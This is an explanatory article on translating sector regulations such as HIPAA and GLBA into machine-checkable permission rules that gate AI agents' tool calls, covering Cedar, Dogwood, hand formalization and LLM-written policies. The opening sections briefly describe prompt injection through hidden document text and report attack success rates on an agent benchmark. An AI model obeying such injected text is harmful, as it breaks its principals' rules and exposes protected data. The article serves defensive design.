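# Translating Sector Regulations into Machine-Checkable Permissions for AI Agents

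## What would it mean to turn a regulation into a permission a machine can check?

Turning a regulation into a machine-checkable permission means writing a legal rule as formal conditions that a program can test before an action goes ahead. Banks and hospitals have long done something like this with software that controls which employees may open which files. The task has grown since organisations began to give work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling software tools as well as writing text. Each request to a tool, known as a tool call, consists of the name of a function, such as one that reads a patient record or releases a payment, and the arguments it needs, such as a patient number or an amount.

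The model produces only text. A separate program, the orchestrator, reads that text and runs the tool. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon Web Services, puts the controls between the model's proposal and the tool's execution, because the model can affect the outside world only through tools. Software in that position is a gate, which allows, refuses or escalates each call before it runs.

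A permission check outside the model works the same way whatever the model has read. By contrast, agents that have the rules only in a prompt still break them at measurable rates, and text hidden in a document they read can override their instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

### One call through a gate

AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent that looks up records and books appointments for patients. After a patient signs in, the agent's calls carry that patient's verified identity, including the patient number adult-patient-001. When the patient asks for their own record, the model proposes a call to a tool named getPatient and fills in the patient number as an argument. The gateway intercepts the call and evaluates its rules using the caller's identity, the tool's name, the arguments, and context such as the time. A rule permits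 the call because the patient number in the argument matches the one in the caller's identity, so the tool runs. If the same patient asks for the record of pediatric-patient-001, no rule permits the call and the gateway refuses it.

The check works because the two numbers come from different sources. The caller's identity comes from a token that the model cannot alter, whereas the model supplies the argument and may have invented it or copied it from a malicious document. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to facts other than identity. Its research gate takes them from the company's own database and a log of earlier events, so an agent cannot get an order changed by asserting that the customer has agreed.

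Some calls need an outcome other than allow or deny. A payment, for example, can fall within the agent's job and still require a manager's approval. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can permit, deny or defer. A deferred call waits for a decision on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and it is denied if nobody decides before it expires. AWS's engine returns only allow or deny, so the agent calls a separate approval tool first, and a rule on the later call checks for the recorded approval. Approvals take up people's attention in both designs, and AWS warns of "approval fatigue" where people have to sign off on too much.

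### A rule in Cedar

The gate needs its rules in a policy language, a formal language for access rules that a program can evaluate. AWS's gate uses Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. With simplified names, the rule about patient records looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Patient,
  action == Action::"getPatient",
  resource == Gateway::"clinic"
)
when {
  context.input has patient_id &&
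  context.input.patient_id == principal.patient_id
};
```

Under this rule, a patient may call getPatient through the clinic's gateway if the call includes a patient number and that number is the patient's own. The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the thing acted on. The "when" clause holds the predicates, the yes-or-no conditions that must also be true.

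The resource in this rule is the gateway. The medical record, which a privacy law protects, appears only as a number among the arguments. AWS does not let rule authors define new kinds of entity or attach custom attributes to a user, so a rule can check a condition such as "the recipient is this patient's doctor" only if another system supplies the answer, for instance as a tag in the caller's token. Much of the work of encoding a regulation is getting such facts to the gateway.

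AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out a fixed way to combine rules. A request is denied if any "forbid" rule matches it, and allowed if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. If no rule matches, the request is denied, which is called default deny.

A gate fails closed if it refuses calls whenever it cannot complete the check, for example because a field is missing or the rule store is unreachable. Default deny does not guarantee this. According to Cedar's security documentation, the engine ignores any rule that produces an error. For a "permit" rule this is harmless, because the request falls through to denial. For a "forbid" rule it can be serious. Suppose a hospital permits its clinicians to read records and forbids access to any record with a "restricted" flag. If the flag is missing from the data and the "forbid" rule does not test for its presence, the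 rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the broad permission lets the call through. Cedar's validator can catch many such mistakes in advance if someone has described the data correctly. Sankar and colleagues go further and treat an error as different from "false". Their gate admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error.

Default deny can also block much of an agent's legitimate work, as the same experiment shows. On DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents with malicious instructions, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read a customer's own records and public data but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, since many of those tasks required changing a record. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and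 Brock (2026) warn that developers who meet too many refusals may switch the protection off.

### Rules that depend on what happened before

Cedar decides each request without any memory of earlier ones. Its designers excluded loops and stored state so that evaluation always terminates, identical requests always get identical answers, and a program can prove facts about a set of rules before anyone uses them. AWS gives the example of a retailer that permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition goods. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders above 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now goes through, even though the longer rule looks stricter. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new version is more permissive, which is a warning a compliance officer would want when reviewing an amendment.

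Many business controls, though, concern sequences: approval before payment, or a ceiling on a day's transfers. No stateless rule can express these unless some other system keeps the history and passes it in. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds conditions on the agent's earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows what this makes possible for a customer-service agent at a retail bank:

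- A prerequisite: no transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for that same account within the past 15 minutes.
- A cumulative limit: no transfer that would bring the total for the past 12 hours above $50,000.
- An approval tied to its object: no refund above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that particular charge within the past 30 minutes.

Other groups have built similarly expressive languages. *Sapien* (2026) describes one in which a policy specifies whole permitted sequences of calls. A new call passes only if adding it to the history forms the beginning of a permitted sequence.

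Rules that depend on an agent's past actions can introduce new mistakes. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports one that AWS itself points out, in which an agent issues three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. With a one-word change, the rule adds up requested transfers instead, and the gate refuses the third. Conditions on history also fall outside Cedar's analysis tools, so anyone who uses them gives up the kind of proof that caught the discount error.

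The hosted version is more limited than the language suggests. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session, whose identifier the caller supplies. A caller who opens a new session starts with an empty history. This is enough to keep a cooperative agent in order during a conversation, but much less useful for a legal control that has to hold for weeks and across several agents.

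### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Legal rules can impose obligations as well as permit or forbid acts. A permission makes an act lawful, often under conditions, and a prohibition makes it unlawful. An obligation requires someone to do something, such as notify a patient, file a report or delete a record, often by a deadline.

A gate that checks calls one at a time can enforce permissions and prohibitions, but only when the regulated act is a tool call. Mondl and colleagues note that Cedar can deny calls but cannot control what an agent writes in conversation. An agent that has lawfully read a record can still repeat its contents to the wrong person in a chat, unless its replies must also pass through a tool.

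Obligations are harder, because a gate only evaluates requests. AWS's bank example includes an instruction to redact any Social Security number from a customer's complaint before storing it. The gate can block the filing of a complaint that contains such a number, but it can't redact the number. And if the agent neglects a duty by making no call at all, the gate has nothing to evaluate.

Rule writers can turn some obligations into permissions by making them conditions of a later act. For example, "verify the caller" becomes "no transfer without verification", so the agent must verify the caller before it can make the transfer. This works only when there is a later act to block, and a duty to delete a file next March has no later act that naturally depends on it.

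Another approach is to monitor for breaches. *Agentproof* (2026) offers a rule form in which one event must follow another within a set number of steps, and a monitor raises a violation if it does not. But legal deadlines run in days, and a monitor that advances only when the agent acts will not detect that a date has passed. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's developers list rules about what must eventually happen as future work. For now, an obligation with a deadline needs, in addition to the gate, a scheduler or a person to track the date.

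### From statute to tool setting

Several documents, written by different authors, separate a law from a working permission check. American health privacy is a typical case. Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996. The Department of Health and Human Services issued detailed regulations under it and publishes guidance on how to read them. A hospital then writes its own policy for its staff. Someone encodes all or part of that policy as formal rules, and an engineer connects the rules to particular tools with particular settings.

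Most systems today start near the bottom of this chain. The source text in AWS's bank example is a list of controls that a compliance team keeps for human employees. Sankar and colleagues encode the part of a benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Mondl and colleagues work in a medical setting, but their source is a synthetic policy of 88 rules that other researchers had drafted with a language model. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, which presents the company's policy engine and compliance dashboard, also refers to violations of "your organization's policies". A company may set rules stricter than the law and needs rules on matters the law ignores, so starting from company policy is not an engineering defect. But even a gate that enforces company policy without error complies with the law only as far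 as the policy does.

An encoding error occurs when the encoded rule allows something the law forbids or refuses something the law allows. It can enter at any step from statute to code. An agency may misread its statute. Guidance may lag behind an amended regulation. A hospital's policy may rely on a nurse's judgment for something the regulation spells out.

The lower links are easier to inspect, and AWS's own teaching examples contain errors there. One example is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its Cedar code requires an amount below 500. The gate therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, which is a false deny because the rule permits that refund. The hospital example is meant to open appointment slots only between 9 am and 9 pm, but its code forbids requests only when the hour is less than 9 or greater than 21. A request at 9:30 pm has the hour 21, so the code doesn't forbid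 it, which is a false allow. Both errors occur in simple rules that compare a single number with a limit. At the last link, a rule that caps refunds at 2,500 is right if the tool counts in dollars and wrong by a factor of a hundred if it counts in cents.

Formal proof does not remove this problem. Sankar and colleagues prove that their gate never admits a call that the encoded policy denies, but they state that this guarantee is relative to the policy as reviewed. Two of their 45 rules are stricter than the written policy, and these accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped in the retail, airline and telecom tests. Roughly one refusal in ten therefore had no basis in the written policy. Sankar and colleagues knew about the difference and counted it, but a hospital or bank would usually have to discover it from complaints.

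How far up the chain an encoding can reach depends on the kind of law, and three test cases are hard for different reasons. The HIPAA minimum-necessary standard limits the use, disclosure and request of protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information under that law, to what is reasonably needed for the purpose. It is hard to encode because two identical calls can serve different purposes. Segregation of duties in finance divides a sensitive process so that no one party can complete it alone. It is hard because the answer depends on who carried out the earlier steps, perhaps weeks ago and in another system. Data-retention law requires organisations to keep some records for a set period and to delete others on schedule, unless a legal hold (a duty to preserve records relevant to litigation or an investigation) suspends the deletion. It is hard because the same deletion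 can be forbidden one day, required the next and forbidden again once a lawsuit begins.

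## How is a statute translated into logic by hand?

To translate a statute by hand, someone splits it into separate rules, works out how the rules combine, and replaces each legal concept with a predicate. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, did this for the clauses on sending personal information in two American laws, HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA). The GLBA limits how banks and other financial institutions share their customers' data. They believed theirs was the first complete formalization of those parts of either law. The formulas take up about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations alongside them.

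### Splitting the text

Legal sentences often combine several acts and leave out who performs them. Breaux and Antón address this first in *Mining Rule Semantics to Understand Legislative Compliance*, using a method from requirements engineering, the branch of software work that turns people's needs into specifications. They rewrite each sentence to describe exactly one activity and name the actor. A sentence that lets providers charge for copying and sending records becomes three statements: providers copy records, providers send records, and providers may charge patients for the cost of both. They then label each activity as a right or an obligation and link activities through rules with preconditions and effects, known as production rules.

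Breaux and Antón tried the method on a government fact sheet that explains HIPAA to patients, and extracted 15 rights, 19 obligations and 12 rules in 11 person-hours. The Privacy Rule, the main HIPAA regulation on health information, has eighteen times as many words, so translating it at the same pace would take about 200 person-hours. This estimate is probably too low, because the fact sheet leaves out the regulation's 439 cross-references, each of which qualifies the sentence that contains it.

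DeYoung and colleagues consider this work complementary to their own because a clean list of single-activity statements could make the logician's job easier. But a list of rights and duties is not enough to determine whether a disclosure is lawful when one clause permits it and another restricts it.

### Combining permissions and prohibitions

DeYoung and colleagues sort clauses into positive and negative norms. A positive norm allows a transmission if its condition holds. For example, a hospital may disclose protected health information for a health care provider's treatment activities. A negative norm allows a transmission only if its condition holds, as when a hospital needs the patient's authorization to disclose psychotherapy notes. Meeting a negative norm's condition does not by itself make the disclosure lawful.

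With P for positive norms and N for negative norms, the formula is:

```
lawful(sender, recipient, message) =
    (P1 or P2 or ... or Pm)
    and
    (N1 and N2 and ... and Nn)
```

A transmission is lawful if at least one positive norm and every negative norm hold. A negative norm is a conditional, such as "if this is a psychotherapy note, there must be an authorization", so it holds automatically for any message without such notes. The law as a whole becomes a single requirement that, at every moment, any transmission that occurs must be lawful.

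Prohibitions override permissions because the formula joins the two with "and". Suppose a hospital sends psychotherapy notes to another provider for treatment, without authorization. The treatment norm holds but the authorization norm fails, so the disclosure is forbidden no matter how many other permissions apply. HIPAA's wording supports this reading, since the psychotherapy clause applies "notwithstanding" nearly everything else in its part of the regulation. DeYoung and colleagues found that this precedence matched the intent of both laws.

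Cedar combines its rules in the same way, so a positive norm can become a "permit" rule and a negative norm a "forbid" rule. An exception to a negative norm adds a second way to satisfy it, so the encoder joins the norm and the exception with "or". Writing the exception as a separate permission would create a false deny, because the negative norm would still be unsatisfied. An exception to a positive norm narrows the permission, so the encoder joins the two with "and". For example, a hospital may report domestic violence only if it also informs the victim.

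The 84 HIPAA clauses in the encoding consist of 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. The 15 GLBA clauses consist of 5 negative norms and 10 exceptions, with no positive norms. HIPAA forbids every disclosure it does not list, whereas GLBA allows every disclosure it does not restrict. To make the formula work for GLBA, DeYoung and colleagues add a positive norm that is always true. The Cedar equivalent is a rule that permits everything. Without it, default deny would block every disclosure a bank may lawfully make.

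### Choosing the predicates

Privacy laws refer to roles, kinds of data, purposes, beliefs and times, and seldom to named individuals or files. The encoding needs predicates for all five categories.

The encoding separates the roles a person holds from the role in which the person is currently acting. A bank's customer remains a customer for years but spends most of that time acting as a parent or a professor. The bank's duty to send a yearly privacy notice depends on the role the person holds. Kinds of data form a hierarchy, so a ban on sending PHI also covers psychotherapy notes. Purposes also form a hierarchy, so giving a blood test counts as treatment.

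Conditions about time use operators such as "at some time in the past", "since" and "until", together with a clock. For example, GLBA lets a bank share certain data with an outside company only after the consumer has had a chance to object. In the encoding, the bank must have sent a notice at least *c* units of time ago, and the consumer must not have opted out since. The statutory clause sets no value for *c*, so somebody has to choose one before a program can run the rule, and a poor choice is an encoding error.

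Beliefs are harder still. One HIPAA clause lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects that a crime caused it. The encoding has six conditions:

- The sender is acting as a covered entity, meaning an organisation or professional that HIPAA binds.
- The recipient is acting as a law enforcement official.
- The patient has died.
- The information is PHI.
- The purpose is to report the death.
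- The sender believes that the death may have resulted from a crime.

Without the last condition, the clause would let hospitals give the police information about anyone who had died. But that condition depends on a suspicion, which a program cannot derive from recorded data, so it is a subjective predicate. DeYoung and colleagues name the predicate but do not define it, and rely on a person to decide whether it is true.

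### From a clause to a tool call: psychotherapy notes

Psychotherapy notes are a therapist's record of counselling conversations, kept apart from the rest of the medical file. Under 45 CFR 164.508(a)(2), a covered entity needs the patient's authorization to use or disclose them, with several exceptions. One exception allows the notes' originator, normally the therapist who wrote them, to use them for treatment.

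*Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), a companion report, contains the full encoding. The core of the encoding is a negative norm. If the sender is acting as a covered entity and the data are psychotherapy notes, the sender must have obtained a valid authorization for this recipient, this information and this purpose. The report omits the exception for the originator because that exception covers a *use* of the notes, and the model represents only disclosures from one party to another.

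For an agent in a clinic, the omitted exception may well be the everyday case. A therapist asks the agent to summarise last week's session, and the agent calls a tool that reads the therapist's own notes. A gate therefore needs a rule for uses as well. An illustrative version in Cedar could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"readNote",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has note_type && (
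    context.note_type != "psychotherapy" ||
    (context has authorization_valid &&
     context.authorization_valid) ||
    (context has author_id &&
     context has caller_id &&
     context has purpose &&
     context.author_id == context.caller_id &&
     context.purpose == "treatment")
  )
};
```

The rule blocks the reading of a note unless the note is of another type, a valid authorization exists, or the caller wrote the note and wants it for treatment. The "has" tests guard against missing facts. Even if this rule doesn't block a call, a separate "permit" rule must allow it. The rule leaves out the clause's other exceptions, such as those for training students in mental health and defending a lawsuit that the patient has brought. Until someone adds those exceptions, the gate will wrongly deny calls that fall under them.

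The 2010 encoding does not specify which system supplies each fact. In a typical hospital the likely sources would be these:

| Fact | Likely source | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The note is a psychotherapy note | Document type in the health record system | Someone filed it under a general type |
| Who wrote the note | Author field in the same system | A colleague entered it for the therapist |
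| Who is calling | Sign-in token | The agent runs under its own account, not the therapist's |
| The purpose is treatment | No direct record; an appointment or care-team entry can stand in | The therapist has an appointment but wants the note for something else |
| A valid authorization exists | Store of signed forms and revocations | A revocation arrived on paper and nobody entered it |

The exception in the third row covers use by the originator, so the encoder must also decide whether a call by the originator's agent legally counts as use by the originator.

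If a hospital's lawyers approve one standard authorization form in advance, the gate only has to compare fields and dates. The regulation requires the form to describe the information, the people who may disclose and receive it, and the purpose. The form must also have a signature and an expiry date or event, explain the right to revoke, and be in plain language. A program cannot judge whether language is plain, so the lawyers do that when they approve the form.

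Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, measured how much such preparation helps. They counted atoms, each of which is one predicate applied to particular people, data or times. The core of the psychotherapy clause has 41 atoms, of which 37 are subjective. They judged that a little design effort could make all 37 machine-checkable. This seems slightly optimistic, because an authorization is also invalid if the hospital knows that material information in it is false, and a standard form does not record what the hospital knows.

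Purpose is harder to establish for an agent. Garg and colleagues assume that the sender labels each message with its purpose and the kinds of data it contains, and they acknowledge that the data labels may be inaccurate. If the model writes the labels, the gate relies on the model's own stated reason for requesting the note. The purpose, like the caller's identity, has to come from outside the model.

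### Decisions the text leaves to the encoder

Anyone translating a statute into formal logic has to answer questions that a reader of the law can leave unanswered. Several of the answers DeYoung and colleagues gave would change what a gate allows.

The clearest case is GLBA's rule on passing information along. A company that receives customer data from a bank may share it with another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have shared it with that company directly. Suppose a bank sends data to company A, which lawfully sends it to B, and B now wants to send it to C. The clause as written does not restrict B, because B did not receive the data from a financial institution. DeYoung and colleagues call this a loophole and offer a corrected formula that covers any information originating at a bank. But an engineer who built a gate with their correction would be changing the rule, because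 the gate would refuse transfers that the enacted text allows. A legislature or a court should decide whether to close the loophole.

Because the same clause refers to the law's own definition of a lawful disclosure, the formula for "lawful" contains "lawful", and such a definition can have more than one solution. DeYoung and colleagues choose the greatest solution, which treats as lawful every disclosure that the law does not rule out. The clause also does not specify whether the bank's hypothetical disclosure must be lawful now or must have been lawful earlier. DeYoung and colleagues assume that it means now.

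HIPAA allows a hospital to give information to a public health authority to control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues found nothing in the law on whether that purpose also binds the authority's later uses. A strict reading, under which it does, protects patients better but can obstruct care. For example, if a doctor sent blood to an outside laboratory and forgot to list billing among the permitted purposes, the laboratory could not bill the patient and would not complete the analysis.

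Two competent teams can also encode the same sentence differently. HIPAA lets a covered entity use or disclose PHI "for its own treatment, payment, or health care operations". An earlier encoding by Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram, in the logic language Datalog, requires the message to stay inside the organisation. DeYoung and colleagues require only that the purpose be the organisation's own, and say they do not know which reading is right. A hospital that sends a bill to an outside collection firm would comply under DeYoung and colleagues' encoding but not under the earlier one.

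Sometimes the encoders added a condition. The clause on disclosure for treatment refers to "a health care provider", and DeYoung and colleagues took this to mean a provider who treats that patient, so that providers could not learn about people they do not treat. The restriction is sensible, but the clause does not state it. If the regulators meant the broader reading, denying a disclosure because it fails the extra condition is a false deny.

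DeYoung and colleagues also left some provisions out. One GLBA section tells agencies to set standards for keeping customer records secure, but it gives no rule for any particular transmission. A HIPAA provision makes a covered entity noncompliant if it knew that a recipient of its data had a pattern of violations, which is also not a test for a single message. They call such provisions non-operational. The model also cannot track stored records, so it omits the duty to retain signed authorizations. Where GLBA depends on another statute, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the encoding uses one undefined predicate for compliance with that entire statute. The formalization is therefore complete only for rules about sending information, which is a small part of what an agent's tools do.

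### When the answer is unknown

A gate often lacks some of the facts it needs. Garg and colleagues handle this by letting an atom be true, false or unknown. They call a predicate objective if a program can decide it from logs or by calculation, as with who sent a message to whom. Subjective predicates stay unknown until a person supplies a value. An objective fact can also be unknown because it lies in the future, another system holds it, or the log has gaps.

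Unknown values do not always block an answer. The clause about suspicious deaths grants permission only if all six of its conditions hold. If the recipient is not a law enforcement official, the clause grants no permission, whatever the hospital suspected. If the other five conditions hold, the answer depends on what the hospital suspected.

Garg and colleagues' algorithm, *reduce*, takes a policy and a log. It replaces each atom whose value the log determines with true or false, and returns what remains as a smaller policy. When more information arrives, it runs again on the remainder. They prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the remainder is equivalent to the original policy for every later version of the log, and that the remainder contains only atoms whose value is still unknown.

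One of their examples is a rule that a records department must answer a patient's request for her own data as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. On day 3, Alice asks for her medical record. The first run returns an open duty to answer her by day 33. On day 11, Bob, who works in the records department, sends her a message. The second run confirms the sender, the recipient and that the message met the deadline. A person still has to decide whether the message contained her medical record and whether an earlier answer, on day 3 or day 7, was feasible.

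Garg and colleagues designed *reduce* for auditing after the event. It can run as a live monitor only if the policy contains no subjective predicates or future obligations and *reduce* has the complete log of past events. Few HIPAA clauses meet these requirements without preparation. For the rest, DeYoung and colleagues propose that access controls assume the unknown conditions hold, let the request through and leave the check to a later audit. They reason that a doctor in an emergency cannot wait for someone to approve access to a file.

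That reasoning only partly applies to agents. A gate that can defer a call does not have to allow or deny it immediately when a value is unknown, and an agent preparing a routine disclosure can usually wait, unlike an emergency doctor. Information that was wrongly disclosed also cannot be recalled, even if an audit later finds the disclosure. Allowing calls with unknown values makes the most sense when delay could harm a patient and the data stay inside the hospital.

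### What the counts measure

DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much human checking each clause would need per disclosure, and found that 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 8 of the 15 GLBA clauses would need none. Another 30 HIPAA clauses and 4 GLBA clauses would need a little work from a trained non-expert, bringing the totals to 47 and 12. These totals therefore include clauses that a machine cannot enforce alone. For the 30 HIPAA clauses, a person still has to look at each disclosure, for instance to confirm its purpose. The remaining 37 HIPAA clauses need more substantial effort from medical or legal experts.

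Even the 17 depend on preparation, such as using standard forms and designing jobs so that a condition is always true. If a hospital's information desk can see only directory information and answers only directory requests, nobody has to check the purpose of each reply. An agent with tools for a single narrow task would have the same advantage, which is a reason to split work among several limited agents.

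Garg and colleagues counted 881 atoms in the same 84 clauses, of which 578 were subjective. They estimated that modest design effort could make 402 of the subjective atoms checkable by machine, leaving 176. With that effort, a program could check every atom in 17 clauses, at least 80% of them in 24 more, and at least half in another 29. In 6 clauses it could check none. Only one clause in their table has no subjective atoms, so without that effort a program could fully check only that one.

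A gate that can settle a high percentage of atoms may still be unable to decide most cases. If four out of five conditions hold and the fifth is a doctor's judgment, the program has settled 80% of the atoms but still has no answer. The counts also don't show how many real disclosures a gate could handle, because a hospital might rely on one clause thousands of times a day and on another once a decade. Garg and colleagues point out that a more accurate assessment would need data on how often each clause applies, which they did not have.

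In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues report that their implementation of *reduce* checked simulated logs against the whole Privacy Rule and scaled to logs of realistic size. This is evidence about speed, but simulated logs cannot show whether the formulas match the law. For the subjective conditions that *reduce* leaves unresolved, they designed a second algorithm that advises human auditors on how much to inspect and how often. It learns from past audits and accounts for the audit budget and the losses from violations.

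## Can language models do the translation, and how are their mistakes caught?

Language models can translate a company's written policy into rules that a gate can run, often for a few dollars. On current benchmarks most of the rules are correct, but some of the incorrect ones grant too much access or block an agent's permitted work, so recent systems add checks around the model.

Most of these systems follow the same steps. The model reads the policy and the tool schemas, which list each tool's name and arguments, and proposes rules. Ordinary software tests these rules and rejects, repairs or sends back to the model any that fail. The gate then enforces the accepted rules without using a model.

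People often confuse three different checks:

- The rule is well formed. It parses, refers to tools and facts that exist, and can take effect.
- The rule matches the written policy. It allows and refuses the same calls as the policy's sentences.
- The written policy matches the law.

Software can check a rule's form on its own. Checking the rule against the policy requires an independent interpretation of the policy, such as a reference translation or a person's reading of each sentence. Checking the policy against the law requires legal judgment. The studies below measure form and, on benchmarks, how well rules match the written policy, but none measures whether a working gate follows the law.

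### How a model proposes rules

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, give a detailed account of the process and its failures. They tested their compiler on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers under a written airline or retail policy. The compiler has four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and notes where each one came from.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to propose rules for each clause.
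3. RESOLVE compares the proposals with the tool schemas and repairs or rejects defective ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the final rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and reports every repair and rejection.

Only EXTRACT uses a model, and a fairly small one that runs on a company's own hardware is enough. The model fills in the form "block this tool when this condition holds" rather than writing code, and it picks the condition from a fixed list of predicates. Yu and colleagues adopted this form after some freely written rules came out inverted and blocked the case that the policy allowed. Because the model's output varies between runs, the compiler runs EXTRACT five times and keeps the rules that appear in most runs.

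For each domain, people still have to program the predicates, list the tools that can satisfy each one and list the arguments it reads. The model therefore takes over only part of the work that DeYoung and colleagues did by hand. It decides which predicate a clause calls for and which tools the rule should cover. For example, it turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing a reservation's flights whenever the cabin is basic economy.

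### Rules that cannot work

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their user ID. The model's proposed rule for this clause blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Under that rule, no conversation could have got past its first step. RESOLVE caught the problem because its tables list the tools that can satisfy each condition, and it exempted the two lookup tools from the rule.

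Several other defects recurred. The model attached the airline's confirmation requirement to eight read-only tools, so an agent would have needed the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. Some rules tested an argument the tool does not take. Others required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool, so they would have blocked every call they covered. The table shows what happened to every proposal.

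| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected: tests an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 0 |
| Rejected: no tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: appeared in too few runs | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

RESOLVE also repaired five proposals in each domain, which then went on to the vote. Counting repairs and rejections together, 36.7% of the airline proposals and 13.2% of the retail proposals had a structural defect. The number of survivors is small mostly because the same rule was merged across five runs.

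To test the checks, Yu and colleagues switched them all off for a separate batch of proposals. In that batch, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A larger model, one of the leading commercial ones, still made mistakes on the airline policy. Six of its 91 proposals tested arguments that the tools lacked, and one of its finished rules would have refused every call to all 14 tools.

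Because the checks examine each rule separately, two rules can both pass and still block each other's enabling tools. That leaves the agent as stuck as it would have been under the original authentication rule.

### Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning

A rule can pass every structural test and still grant the wrong access. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, report how badly structural tests can miss this. They work with a standard called Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), in which a policy takes the form of a graph linking users, resources and permitted operations. It comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. An earlier system of theirs ran five tests on the finished graph:

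- Every policy sentence appears in the graph.
- Every link joins the right kinds of items.
- No rule both allows and denies the same access.
- Every obligation has a triggering event and a response.
- No rule appears twice.

The team then planted 120 errors in correct graphs. Each one widened a permission, for example from a patient's medical identifier to the patient's whole record. The five tests caught only 11 of them (9.2%), because a permission to read the whole record is as well formed as a permission to read one field. All 120 errors were of this kind, so the figure is little evidence of how well the tests catch other mistakes.

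Models also make such errors when no one plants them. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) used models to translate 372 access statements into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker and gave the expected answers to test requests. A single prompt translated 15.3% of the statements correctly, and a pipeline that first broke each statement into its parts translated 50.3% correctly. With the single prompt, the model dropped the ownership condition from three of five rules about a person's own records, and a status such as "pending" from four of nine rules that needed one. These samples are tiny, but the errors are serious. Without the ownership condition, a patient entitled to view her own record could view everyone's. Gupta and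 Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that a translation can meet their standard without matching the original intent. Their pipeline also generates the tests from the same extracted parts as the rule, so if it extracts a part incorrectly, the tests can be wrong in the same way and the faulty rule can pass them.

#### Replaying recorded conversations

Testing the rules on past behaviour can reveal that a rule has the wrong meaning. Yu and colleagues take recorded conversations in which an agent worked without a gate and compute which calls the new rules would have refused. If a rule would have refused nearly every use of a tool in conversations that ended successfully, it is probably wrong.

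This test exposed a faulty rule that the compiler had produced for a telecom company during development. The policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The same condition, applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, refused none of the 44 calls to that tool. Yu and colleagues conclude that a repair should target a rule's use with a particular tool, because deleting the whole rule would also have removed a sensible restriction.

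The replay flags a pairing only when the pairing refuses at least 90% of such calls, so it did not flag the basic-economy rule, which refused a smaller share. The airline's policy forbids changing a basic-economy customer's flights but allows a change of cabin. Both changes go through the same tool, and the rule blocks both. In the replayed conversations, the rule refused 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy permitted at least four of them.

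Comparing the compiled rules with a hand-written translation didn't reveal the mistake either. Yu and colleagues had written 16 airline rules as an independent reference, and these agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made in the recorded airline conversations. But the reference contained the same misreading of the basic-economy sentence. Checking against a human translation can therefore miss an encoding error that both translations share.

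#### Translating the rule back into English

In Habib and colleagues' newer system, software writes each finished rule as an English sentence, and a language model judges whether the source sentence states the same thing. This check caught 109 of the 120 widened permissions and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct ones. It also caught 94.6% of 650 planted errors of six kinds, including a wrong actor and a permission turned into a prohibition.

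Real errors were somewhat harder to find. The system translated 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference software. Habib and colleagues compared the results with the source sentences and judged 95.7% of them faithful, leaving 31 errors. The back-translation check, together with a few simple rules for spotting omissions, flagged 75 sentences for human review, a manageable share of about one in ten. These included 26 of the 31 errors. Three of the five missed errors had dropped a condition, which tends to widen access.

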